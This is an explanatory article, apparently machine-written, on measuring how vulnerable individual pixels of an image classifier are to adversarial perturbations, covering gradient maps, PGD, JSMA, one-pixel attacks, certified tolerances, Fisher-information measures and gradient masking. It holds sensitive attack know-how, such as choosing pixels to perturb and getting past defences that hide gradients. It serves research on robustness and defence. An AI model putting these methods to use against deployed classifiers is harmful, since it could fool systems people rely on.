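# Measuring how vulnerable each pixel of an image is to adversarial attack

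## What it means for a pixel to be vulnerable

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the image can make the classifier return a wrong label even when a person sees no difference. Changing some pixels pushes the classifier a long way towards a wrong label, while changing others has almost no effect. A pixel's vulnerability is how easily changing it, alone or together with other pixels, alters the classifier's answer. A vulnerability map is an array the size of the image that holds one vulnerability score per pixel.

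An attacker can use a map of pixel vulnerability to do the same damage with fewer changes, and a defender can use it to find a classifier's weak points. But the scores depend on exactly what the mapmaker measured, so two correct methods can rank the same image's pixels in quite different orders.

### Images, scores and attacks

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, its intensity, usually from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each image in CIFAR-10, a common test set of colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. MNIST, another common test set, contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

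From these numbers the network computes one score for each class, also called a logit, and the class with the highest score becomes its answer. A function called softmax turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The value pᵢ is the classifier's confidence in class i. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is calculated from these confidences. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct class. It approaches 0 as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

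The loss can rise a good deal without the classifier's answer changing, so we also use the margin, which falls below zero exactly when the answer becomes wrong. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If there are only two classes, the margin m also determines the confidence in the correct class, which is 1/(1 + exp(−m)). For example, a margin of 0.8 corresponds to a confidence of 69% and a loss of 0.37.

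An adversarial perturbation is a set of changes, one per pixel value, that someone adds to an image in order to make the classifier wrong. The changes can be very small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a large photograph classifier mislabel images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change that no eye can detect. To compare perturbations, researchers measure their size in one of three main ways:

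- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much they differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.1, the change has an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L-infinity size of 0.1. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, all three sizes equal 1. Carlini and Wagner use these measures because earlier work did, and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

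The budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. For images with values from 0 to 1, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives standard budgets of 8/255 (about 3% of the range) for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. A dense attack changes nearly all pixels by a small amount and usually works under an L-infinity budget. A sparse attack changes few pixels, often by a large amount.

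The attacked image must also be a valid image, so every value has to stay between 0 and 1 (or between 0 and 255 for 8-bit images). Attackers normally enforce this by clipping, which moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Croce and Hein found that earlier attacks with a limit on the total change had not properly accounted for the range, so the attacks were weaker than they should have been and published estimates of robustness were too high.

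Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they know the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, they can only submit images and read the outputs. Someone who measures the vulnerability of their own classifier has white-box access, though some measurements need only the outputs.

With white-box access, an attacker can use optimisation to search for the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. For a linear function of the pixels with weights w, the perturbation changes the function by w·δ. Under a limit of ε per pixel value, the most damaging choice is δ = ε · sign(w), which moves every pixel by the full allowance in its harmful direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the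 Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets it out in these formulas. In an image with thousands of values, these tiny changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are linear enough for the same method to work on them, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. One of the networks they tried misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

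Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step many times on a smaller scale, and it has become the standard dense attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, and α is the step size. The input gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes, and sign reduces each of its entries to plus or minus one. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed one, and in practice also clips it to the valid range.

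Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. PGD is therefore a dependable way to find out whether a dense attack can succeed, but two runs on the same image may change its pixels in different ways.

### Four questions under one name

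A classifier small enough to check by hand makes it easier to see what different authors mean by a vulnerable pixel. Suppose that there are two classes and that an image has four pixels, a, b, c and d, with values 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. Each must stay between 0 and 1. The margin of the correct class is

m = 3a + b − 2c + 0.1d + 1.25

which for this image gives 0.3 + 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.05 + 1.25 = 0.8. The classifier is right, and an attacker has to remove more than 0.8 to make it wrong.

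One measure of a pixel's vulnerability is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes a little. In a linear classifier, the gradient consists of the weights themselves. Ranked by the size of its weight, pixel a comes first with 3, then c with 2, b with 1 and d with 0.1. The sign of each weight gives the harmful direction, which is down for a, b and d and up for c. The gradient of the loss gives the same ranking here because it is the same weights multiplied by a common factor. In a deep network the weights are no longer constant, but close to a given image the network behaves approximately like a linear function. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this approximation to rank pixels by the size of the derivative, and noted that a large derivative marks the pixels that need the smallest change to affect the score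 most. This holds for small changes, but the derivative doesn't measure how far a pixel can move.

A separate question is whether changing one pixel within its allowed range, with the others fixed, can flip the answer. Pixel a is the steepest, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0 removes only 0.3 from the margin. Pixel b can remove 0.2 and d can remove 0.05. Raising pixel c from 0.5 to 1 removes 1.0, so c is the only pixel that can flip the answer by itself, and it does so once it passes 0.9. This is the setting of the one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, describe as a move of any strength along one axis of the space of images. The formal definition in Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, includes both limits used in the example: an L0 size of at most 1, and a lowest and highest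 value for the new pixel.

It is easy to leave the allowed range of pixel values out of such definitions. *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks* (Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero, 2026) defines pixel fragility as the change in one pixel that would make the opposing class's score equal to the predicted class's. The formula, made for one special type of network, sets no limits on the pixel's value. The same calculation on the four pixels gives 0.27 for a, 0.4 for c, 0.8 for b and 8 for d. Pixel a again appears the most fragile, but the change would take it to −0.17, a value no image contains.

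A dense attack changes every pixel at once, and it is useful to know how much the attack depends on each one. With a budget of 0.2 per pixel and PGD steps of 0.1, the image after one step is (0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.4) and the margin has dropped to 0.19. After the second step the image is (0, 0, 0.7, 0.3), since a was already at the bottom of its range, and the margin is −0.12, so the answer has flipped. Together the four changes reduced the margin by 0.92, of which a contributed 0.3, b 0.2, c 0.4 and d 0.02. Restoring any one of a, b and c to its original value makes the margin positive again, so the attack depends on all three, but it does not depend on d.

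That includes b, which seemed unimportant on its own. At this budget the attack overshoots by only 0.12, so it fails without any pixel that contributes more than that. With a budget of 0.3, the total removed grows to 1.13. The attack then still works if either a or b is restored, but it fails if both are, or if c is. With a budget below about 0.16, no dense attack works, so there is no successful attack for the pixels to contribute to. A dependence score therefore has meaning only for a stated attack and budget, and a test that restores one pixel at a time can miss pixels that matter as a group.

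Zhao, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Pixel Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks for Images*, treat vulnerability as specific to the image, the classifier and the attack. They trained a second network to pick out the pixels on which an attack depends. On MNIST, applying PGD's changes to only the most vulnerable 30% of pixels kept 98% of the attack's effect. Separate runs of PGD can produce very different perturbations, so a vulnerability map made from one run may not fit the next.

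The changes discussed so far do harm, but one can also ask how far each pixel can provably move without changing the model's answer. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, give each pixel its own tolerance. They look for the set of tolerances with the largest product for which the answer stays the same when all pixels move at once, in any direction, within their tolerances. These tolerances define the largest safe box around the image.

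In the four-pixel case, the margin can fall inside a box by at most the sum of each weight's size times its pixel's tolerance, and this sum must not exceed 0.8. A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each pixel gets a quarter of the margin, 0.2. Dividing by the weights gives tolerances of 0.067 for a, 0.2 for b, 0.1 for c and 2.0 for d. Since 2.0 is wider than the whole range of pixel values, d may take any value. If all four pixels shared one tolerance, it would be 0.8/6.1, or 0.131. The geometric mean of the tolerances in the uneven box is 0.227. Deep networks have no simple formula for the worst case, so the proof has to rely on computed limits for the scores.

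Carlini and Wagner describe how a successful attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's robustness and a proof gives a lower bound. In the example, the attack succeeds at 0.2 and the proof covers every change up to 0.131 per pixel, while the true threshold is 0.161. The proof's bound is below the threshold because the proof allows for a drop in pixel a that the range makes impossible.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient of the margin | Most it can remove alone | Removed in the dense attack (budget 0.2) | Certified tolerance |
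|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.067 |
| b | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.5 | −2 | 1.0 (flips the answer) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The columns differ largely because of pixel a. It has the largest weight, but the harmful direction is down and its value of 0.1 is near the bottom of the range, so it has little room to move. Pixel c has a smaller weight but five times the room. Croce and Hein prove that, for linear functions with a budget on the total of all changes (the L1 size), the best perturbation takes the pixels in order of gradient size and pushes each to the end of its range until the budget runs out. Under such a budget, the smallest change that flips the four-pixel classifier lowers a by the full 0.1 and then raises c by 0.25.

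The certified tolerances also leave out the range of pixel values, from 0 to 1, so they rank a first, as the gradient does. A proof that included the range would produce a different map, because the answer holds for any values of a, b and d within it as long as c does not exceed 0.625.

The right measure of vulnerability depends on its purpose. The input gradient is enough for a quick survey of a whole image, or for changes small enough that no pixel comes near the end of its range, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the network. If the concern is a faulty sensor element, or an attacker who can alter a few pixels by any amount, the right test changes pixels one at a time over their full range. To reduce the number of pixels that a dense attack changes, or to learn which part of an image it works through, one has to run the attack and measure how much less effective it becomes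 when some of its changes are removed. Only a certified bound can support a claim that a pixel is safe, since a stronger attack might succeed where another failed.

### One image or many

The scores in the table belong to one image. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same for every image, and Liu and colleagues point out that the largest certified box also keeps the same shape and changes only in size. The other two measures vary between images even for a linear classifier. Take a second image with the values (0.5, 0, 1, 0), for which the margin is 0.75. Pixel c is already at the top of its range, so changing it can do no harm. Pixel a now has room to fall, and it is the only pixel that can flip the answer alone. An average over the two images would score a and c as equally vulnerable, although each is vulnerable in only one of them.

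Averages are still useful for describing weak places in the classifier, or in its combination with a kind of image. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Where to Be Adversarial Perturbations Added?*, conjecture that pixels whose gradient is large on average are weak points common to all images. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of such regularity. For an ordinary MNIST classifier, they compared the maps of certified tolerances for every pair of test images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have exactly the same shape. The mean was 0.977, compared with about 0.75 for random maps, though the least similar pair reached only 0.504. For an adversarially trained classifier, which had trained on images attacked with PGD, the mean was 0.996 and the minimum 0.910.

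MNIST suits averaging because its digits are all centred. In photographs the subject's position varies, so an average map may reflect where photographers tend to place things more than it reflects any single picture. A reader who sees a map without its image should first check whether it is an average, and over which images.

### Vulnerability and saliency

Saliency maps look much like vulnerability maps and are sometimes computed in exactly the same way, but people use them to learn what a classifier's answer is based on. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes them as pixel-level pictures of which input regions most influence a model's prediction. The original saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is the size of the gradient of the class score, which is also the simplest measure of sensitivity. They expected the highlighted pixels to coincide with the object in the picture.

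In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an example about money to distinguish local from global attribution. Suppose two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow to a total of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Local attribution measures the effect of an extra dollar, which is nearly ten times greater in the second investment. Global attribution measures how much each investment contributes to the final total, which is $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second. Local attributions help in making adversarial perturbations, while explaining a result usually requires global ones.

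The global calculation multiplies each of the four pixels' weights by the pixel's value. This gives 0.3 for a, 0.2 for b, 0.05 for d and −1.0 for c, which counts against the correct answer. A common way to test a pixel's importance is to black it out, and setting c to 0 raises the margin from 0.8 to 1.8. Someone might well conclude that the classifier is better off without c. That is true, but the test does not show that brightening c is the only single-pixel change that makes the classifier wrong.

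Ancona and colleagues also prove a limit on scoring each pixel with a single number. For the five attribution methods they studied, the scores of a group of pixels add up to the effect of removing that group, for groups of every size, only if the model behaves linearly. In one of their MNIST tests, removing pixels in order of their individual effects did more damage at first, but after about 20 removals the ranking from Integrated Gradients, which considers many pixels together, did more. Vulnerability maps face the same difficulty, since pixels in a deep network interact and a map gives each pixel only one number.

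The two kinds of map can still agree. Enaieh and colleagues used their fragility scores to explain the predictions of a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels. They set pixels to grey in order of rank and averaged the classifier's confidence as they went. A result near 0.8 meant that the ranking was uninformative, and one near 0.5 meant that it had found the pixels that matter. Fragility reached 0.540, against 0.559 for SHAP and 0.736 for Integrated Gradients, two standard explanation methods. However, the classifier was right on only about 78% of the test images, and the fragility maps for two of the four patients shown strongly emphasised the background. It is hard to tell from a fragility score whether the classifier uses the background or is merely easily disrupted there. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*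 (2026) makes the same distinction about its own sensitivity maps. They change a great deal under adversarial perturbation, which is evidence of sensitivity to that perturbation but not, by itself, evidence that the maps have found the medical or causal basis of the prediction.

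## Measuring sensitivity with gradients

The input gradient gives the quickest vulnerability map. It measures how fast a single number computed from the classifier's output changes with each pixel value. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to adjust a network's weights in training, finds every derivative with one forward and one backward pass through the classifier. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 derivatives, three per pixel.

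The number to differentiate can be the loss or the margin. With two classes, both rank the pixels the same way, as they did for the four-pixel classifier, because the loss gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the confidence in the correct class. With more classes, the loss gradient includes every wrong class, weighted by the classifier's confidence in it, while the margin gradient compares the correct class only with the highest-scoring wrong class.

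The next step is to take the absolute value of each derivative and then combine the colour channels. Suppose the derivatives for a pixel's red and blue values are +2 and −2. Adding them first gives zero, yet an attacker who raises red and lowers blue by 0.01 each moves the output by 0.04. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute values, and others take the mean. The mean suits a limit on the change to each pixel value, because it is proportional to the damage when every channel changes by the full limit. The signs are worth keeping in a separate array because they give the harmful direction. The derivatives should also be taken with respect to the original pixel values. Many classifiers first rescale each channel, and a derivative with respect to the rescaled values is in different units.

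Averaging the absolute values of the gradients over many images describes the classifier instead of one image. The choice between loss and margin matters more here than it does for a single image. In a two-class classifier, the factor 1 − p gives an image classified correctly with 99% confidence a weight of 0.01 in an average of loss gradients, and one at 50% a weight of 0.5. The average therefore mostly reflects images where the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, whereas margin gradients don't have this factor.

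### Jacobian saliency maps

An early method for turning gradients into a choice of pixels was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The attacker picks a wrong class t and tries to make the classifier return it. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives with one row per class and one column per pixel value, so it records how each pixel moves every class's output F. Brightening a pixel helps the attacker if it raises the output for t and lowers the other outputs taken together. Pixel i therefore gets the score

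S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if the first factor is positive and the sum inside the second is negative, and 0 otherwise. The same rule with both signs reversed finds the pixels to darken.

Few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the others combined, and a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition. Added together, their derivatives are 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions, with a score of 26.6.

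On MNIST, the attack turned the best pair of pixels fully white, dropped them from the search because they could not get any brighter, recomputed the Jacobian and repeated. It made the network choose the target class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Darkening pixels instead worked in only 64.7% of attempts. Papernot and colleagues took derivatives of the class scores before softmax because softmax produced extreme derivatives and less accurate maps.

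Searching for pairs of pixels takes a lot of computation. A digit image has 306,936 pairs and a 224 by 224 photograph has about 1.26 billion, and the Jacobian needs one row for every class. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Jacobian with two gradients. One gives the direction that lowers the current class's score, and the other gives the direction that lowers that score while raising the scores of all other classes. The attack divides each gradient by its mean absolute value, multiplies the first by the number of classes, adds the two, and changes the highest-ranked pixels one at a time. It also tries several likely wrong classes in turn, with an extra push towards each. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it tries 32.

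| Pixel choice | CIFAR-10, 8 pixels | CIFAR-100, 8 pixels | ImageNet, 196 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| JSMA | 43.8% (11.8 ms) | 43.9% (61.2 ms) | out of memory |
| Weighted JSMA | 51.6% (8.6 ms) | 49.8% (51.1 ms) | out of memory |
| FastJSMA | 44.0% (0.3 ms) | 45.3% (0.8 ms) | 54.9% (7.9 ms) |

The table gives success rates and times per image against a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Weighted JSMA, an earlier variant that takes class confidences into account, is still the most effective in the cases where it can run.

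Gao and colleagues' formula is a different rule from the original, although they call the two mathematically equivalent. Their formula adds the two gradients, so a large value in one can outweigh the wrong sign in the other, whereas the original rule gives such a pixel zero. On ImageNet the first gradient also has 1,000 times the weight of the second, so it almost entirely determines the ranking. The gap between 54.9% and 3.0% is therefore good evidence that a fairly plain gradient can pick out a few pixels that matter.

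### One map for a whole classifier

Hwang and colleagues wanted a map that holds for a classifier in general. Their expected input gradient for the pixel in row i and column j is

g(i, j) = (1 / K|X|) Σₓ Σₖ |∂L(x, y)/∂xᵢⱼₖ|

where X is a set of images, |X| is how many there are, and K is the number of colour channels. This is the procedure above with the loss as the number, the mean over channels, and an average over images.

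They used a mask test to check whether g identifies vulnerable pixels. They attacked ImageNet validation images with 1,000 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.031, then kept the attack's changes only at the top p% of pixels by g, or only at the bottom p%, and restored the original values everywhere else. They did this for the convolutional networks ResNet-101, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, with both L2 and L-infinity PGD. In all six cases, changes to the top-ranked pixels did more damage than changes to the bottom-ranked ones. They did not include a random mask, so the test doesn't show how much either group differs from randomly chosen pixels.

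Because the formula for g averages over X, g can depend on the distribution of the data, contrary to their remark that it depends only on the model. Many networks contain max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in a small group. Suppose a network's margin is the larger of two pixels, a and b. In each image, the gradient is then 1 for the brighter pixel and 0 for the other. Ranking the two pixels by g could therefore give opposite orders for photographs lit from the left and photographs lit from the right.

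The remark holds in special cases. In a linear classifier with two classes, the ranking is the same for every set of images, and a pixel the network never uses has zero gradient for every image. Hwang and colleagues tested their masks only on ImageNet, so their results support the idea that one map can work for many photographs of that kind. Testing the stronger claim would require computing g from quite different sets of images and comparing the maps.

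### Moving the sensitive pixels

The second half of the same paper is an experiment on where sensitivity comes from. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, and the stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. A one-pixel kernel with a stride of two reads every second pixel of every second row and skips three quarters of the image.

Hwang and colleagues built a module, which they call the Pixel Robustness Manipulator, around such a layer and placed it in front of each classifier. The module is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and it has to reconstruct the whole image F(X) from the quarter of the pixels on the grid. It then passes a blend of the reconstruction and the original to the classifier:

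output = λF(X) + (1 − λ)X

With λ at 0 the classifier receives the original image, and with λ at 1 it receives only the module's reconstruction. For each λ, the researchers compared the grid with the top 25% of pixels by g, using intersection over union. This is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| λ | ResNet-101 accuracy | ResNet-101 overlap | VGG-19 overlap | DenseNet-121 overlap |
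|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| 0.2 | 77.2% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 82.5% |
| 0.4 | 76.3% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 1.0 | 69.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An overlap of 12.5% may look like a weak version of the final pattern, but it is about what chance produces. If two masks each cover a fraction p of the image and one is random, they share p² of the image on average and together cover 2p − p². The overlap is therefore

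p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.25 this is 0.25/1.75, or 14.3%. All three networks start at or just below that value, so before the change their most sensitive pixels were no more likely than chance to lie on the grid. At λ = 0.4, ResNet-101's overlap is 93.1%, so about 96% of its most sensitive quarter of pixels lie on the grid, and its accuracy is 1.1 percentage points lower.

The chain rule can explain the shift. A pixel off the grid affects the classifier only through the term (1 − λ)X, while a grid pixel also affects it through F, by helping to fill in its neighbours. As a rough model, suppose that each grid pixel alone determines a block of four pixels in the reconstruction, and that the classifier's gradient is the same at all four. At λ = 0.4, the gradient at a grid pixel is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 times its original value, and the gradient at any other pixel is 0.6 times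 its original value. Real gradients vary within a block, so the gap will usually be smaller, but even a modest gap is enough to reorder the pixels.

The fine-scale pattern in a gradient map can therefore come from how the first layers read the image, and ordinary networks have milder forms of the same effect. Backpropagation through a strided convolution leaves checkerboards in the gradients of classifiers that shrink the image as they process it, according to *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example in which a 2 by 2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 is applied with a stride of two to a blank 16 by 16 image. One pixel in each block of four has a gradient of −1 and the other three have +1. Taking absolute values would remove this pattern, but would not if the weights differed in size.

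The ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 networks in *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) also contain convolutions with a kernel of one and a stride of two, which send gradient to only a quarter of their input positions. Average pooling replaces each small group of values by its mean, so it sends gradient to every value in the group. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), networks with average pooling were more robust than networks with strided convolutions or max-pooling. One can check whether a regular grid in a map comes from the architecture by shifting the image by one pixel and computing the map again, since a pattern caused by the layers stays in the same place.

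Hwang and colleagues also used the module as a defence. An attacker who computes a perturbation for the classifier with the module puts most of the change on the grid. Before classifying the attacked image, the defender shifts it by one pixel, which moves the changes onto pixels that matter much less. Against PGD on ImageNet, this kept accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 77.4% without an attack and 20.9% for the best of three earlier defences. The 68.8% is close to the 69.1% that ResNet-101 reaches at λ = 1, which suggests that the shift removed almost all of the attack's effect.

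The result holds only against an attacker who knows the weights but does not know about the shift. An attacker who knows about it can take the gradient through the shift and the network together, find the sensitive grid one pixel over, and attack there. Choosing the shift at random would not help much either, since a grid with a spacing of two has only four positions. At λ = 1 the network reads entirely separate pixels for each position, so under a limit on the change per pixel an attacker could attack all four at full strength in a single image. Hwang and colleagues describe the setting as a weak attack and leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

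### Measures based on Fisher information

A plain gradient follows one number, such as the loss. Fisher information follows all the class confidences together. If g_c is the gradient of log p_c, where p_c is the confidence in class c, the Fisher information matrix of an image is

F(x) = Σ_c p_c g_c g_cᵀ

For a small change δ to the image, ½ δᵀF(x)δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new confidences. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and computing it does not require the correct label.

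Sengupta and Anastasio use this matrix directly in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*. For one of their 1,024 × 1,024 pixel chest X-rays, it would have about a trillion entries. But its rank is at most one less than the number of classes, so they can compute what they need from one gradient per class and a matrix with one row per class. The leading eigenvector is the direction in which a change of fixed L2 length moves the confidences most. They project the image onto the leading eigenvectors to get a sensitive component, and the rest of the image is the complementary component.

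With two classes, the map ranks pixels exactly as the gradient of the margin s does, where s is the difference between the two scores. The matrix is then p₁p₂ ∇s∇sᵀ. Its only direction is ∇s, so the sensitive component is ∇s times a constant. Two of their three tasks, finding an enlarged heart in X-rays and detecting a simulated signal in brain scans, have two classes. Only the third, which sorts retinal scans into normal and two kinds of disease, can give a different result.

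In their main test they replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with random noise, first at the most sensitive places and then at the least sensitive, and compared the classifier's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The Fisher maps produced the largest contrast in every task, ahead of six explanation methods including DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM, though the six did not include the plain gradient. The comparison also slightly favoured the Fisher maps, because their least sensitive pixels came from a separate complementary map, while each of the other methods used a single map to find both the most and the least sensitive pixels.

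The maps also differed between networks of similar accuracy. On the X-rays, VGG16's sensitive pixels clustered near the edges of the heart, and ResNet-18's were more spread out.

The older influence measure from Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, divides by the Fisher matrix instead:

FI = ∇f F⁺ ∇fᵀ

Here f is minus the log of the confidence in the predicted class, and F⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse that exists for every matrix. FI is the largest possible ratio of the squared change in f to the squared distance that the confidences move. Unlike the gradient, FI does not depend on units. Multiplying the input by k changes the size of the gradient by a factor of k but leaves FI the same. FI can therefore be used to compare changes to pixels with changes to the network's weights, or one layer with another.

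For ranking the pixels of a single image, this property is a mixed blessing. When the change is to one grey-scale pixel, the formula reduces to

FI(i) = (∂ log p / ∂xᵢ)² / Σ_c p_c (∂ log p_c / ∂xᵢ)²

where p is the confidence in the predicted class. Doubling a pixel's effect on every class multiplies the top and the bottom by four, so the strength of the pixel cancels. With two classes, every pixel that has any effect gets the same score, (1 − p)/p. In the four-pixel classifier, pixel a with a weight of 3 and pixel d with a weight of 0.1 would both score 0.45. With ten classes the scores do differ, but they measure what share of a pixel's effect falls on the predicted class, and not how large the effect is.

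Something similar happens when the change may cover the whole image. If the image can move every class's confidence independently, which is normal with hundreds or thousands of pixel values, FI equals (1 − p)/p, so it depends only on the confidence p. Shu and Zhu added 3,000 images of overlapping digits to MNIST and tried to find them using FI, calculated from the confidence in the labelled class. FI did better than the size of the gradient on precision and recall, though the two scored almost the same on another standard curve. Since FI depends only on confidence here, the experiment in effect tested whether low confidence or a steep gradient is a better sign of an odd image.

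Shu and Zhu made vulnerability maps by computing FI for each pixel and for squares 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide around it. On one CIFAR-10 image and one MNIST image, the vulnerable areas lay mainly in or around the object. They also took two images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with high confidence and changed only the pixel with the highest FI in each, which changed the prediction both times. They chose these images partly for their large FI and did not test the pixel with the largest gradient for comparison, so the experiment shows only that the measure can find a vulnerable pixel.

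### Where gradients mislead

A gradient describes the classifier at one point, so it can be almost zero even when the confidence in the correct class drops steeply nearby. One cause is saturation. As that confidence approaches 1, the gradient of the loss approaches 0, and the computer may round it to exactly 0. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in classifiers that tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. For one image, the scores for the two classes were 49.2 and −48.6. The confidence in the second class was too small for the computer's arithmetic, the confidence in the first was computed as exactly 1, and every entry of the gradient was 0. One of their networks, a ResNet-20, gave an all-zero gradient for all 1,000 bubble images they tried.

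These were ordinary undefended networks, and a zero gradient did not mean that they were safe. That ResNet-20 did withstand small changes, but at a budget of 64/255 an attack that followed the margin, the difference between the two scores, fooled it on half of the images, while the same attack following the cross-entropy loss fooled it on none. A second ResNet-20, trained on a set that also contained ambiguous marks, was far weaker. At a budget of 8/255, the cross-entropy attack left 30.4% of the images correctly classified and the margin attack left none. A blank map should therefore be recomputed with the margin before anyone concludes that the pixels are safe.

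The margin can still be flat in some regions. Papernot and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute the logical AND of two inputs. With the first input fixed at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raised the output from 0.11 to 0.95. The derivative was small when the second input was near 0, so a gradient computed there does not reveal the jump at larger values.

The limited range of pixel values causes errors in the other direction, by making pixels look vulnerable when they have nowhere to go. The remedy is to multiply by the available room. Croce and Hein define the room as 1 − x when the harmful direction is brighter and x when it is darker. With a budget ε per pixel value, the corrected score is

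|gradient| × min(ε, room)

For the four-pixel classifier, this reproduces two columns of the earlier table: what each pixel contributed to the dense attack when ε = 0.2, and the most each can remove alone when ε = 1. The correction matters most for images such as MNIST digits, where most of the background is already black. It also changes how many pixels an attack needs. If pixel values had no limits, the steepest step under a budget on the total change would change only one pixel. Croce and Hein calculate that for random images the limits spread a budget of 12 over more than 24 pixels on average.

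Gradients can also be noisy. Neighbouring pixels can have very different derivatives for reasons that have little to do with the picture, such as the strides described above, and a classifier with random steps gives a new map on every run. Averaging over the random steps helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) plots the loss of a classifier that adds random noise to its input, and the surface is full of spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother. Averaging over many runs brought out its large-scale shape, though small spikes remained.

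Some defences hide the gradient, an effect known as gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sort the causes into gradients that are missing or wrong because a step cannot be differentiated, gradients that depend on chance, and gradients that shrink or explode in very deep computations. They examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects, then broke six of these completely and one partly. When a step cannot be differentiated, they run the real step forwards and substitute a similar smooth one when computing the gradient. When the gradient depends on chance, they average it over many random draws. Both techniques can also be used to map the sensitivity of each pixel.

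Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack's gradients are not working:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated one.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

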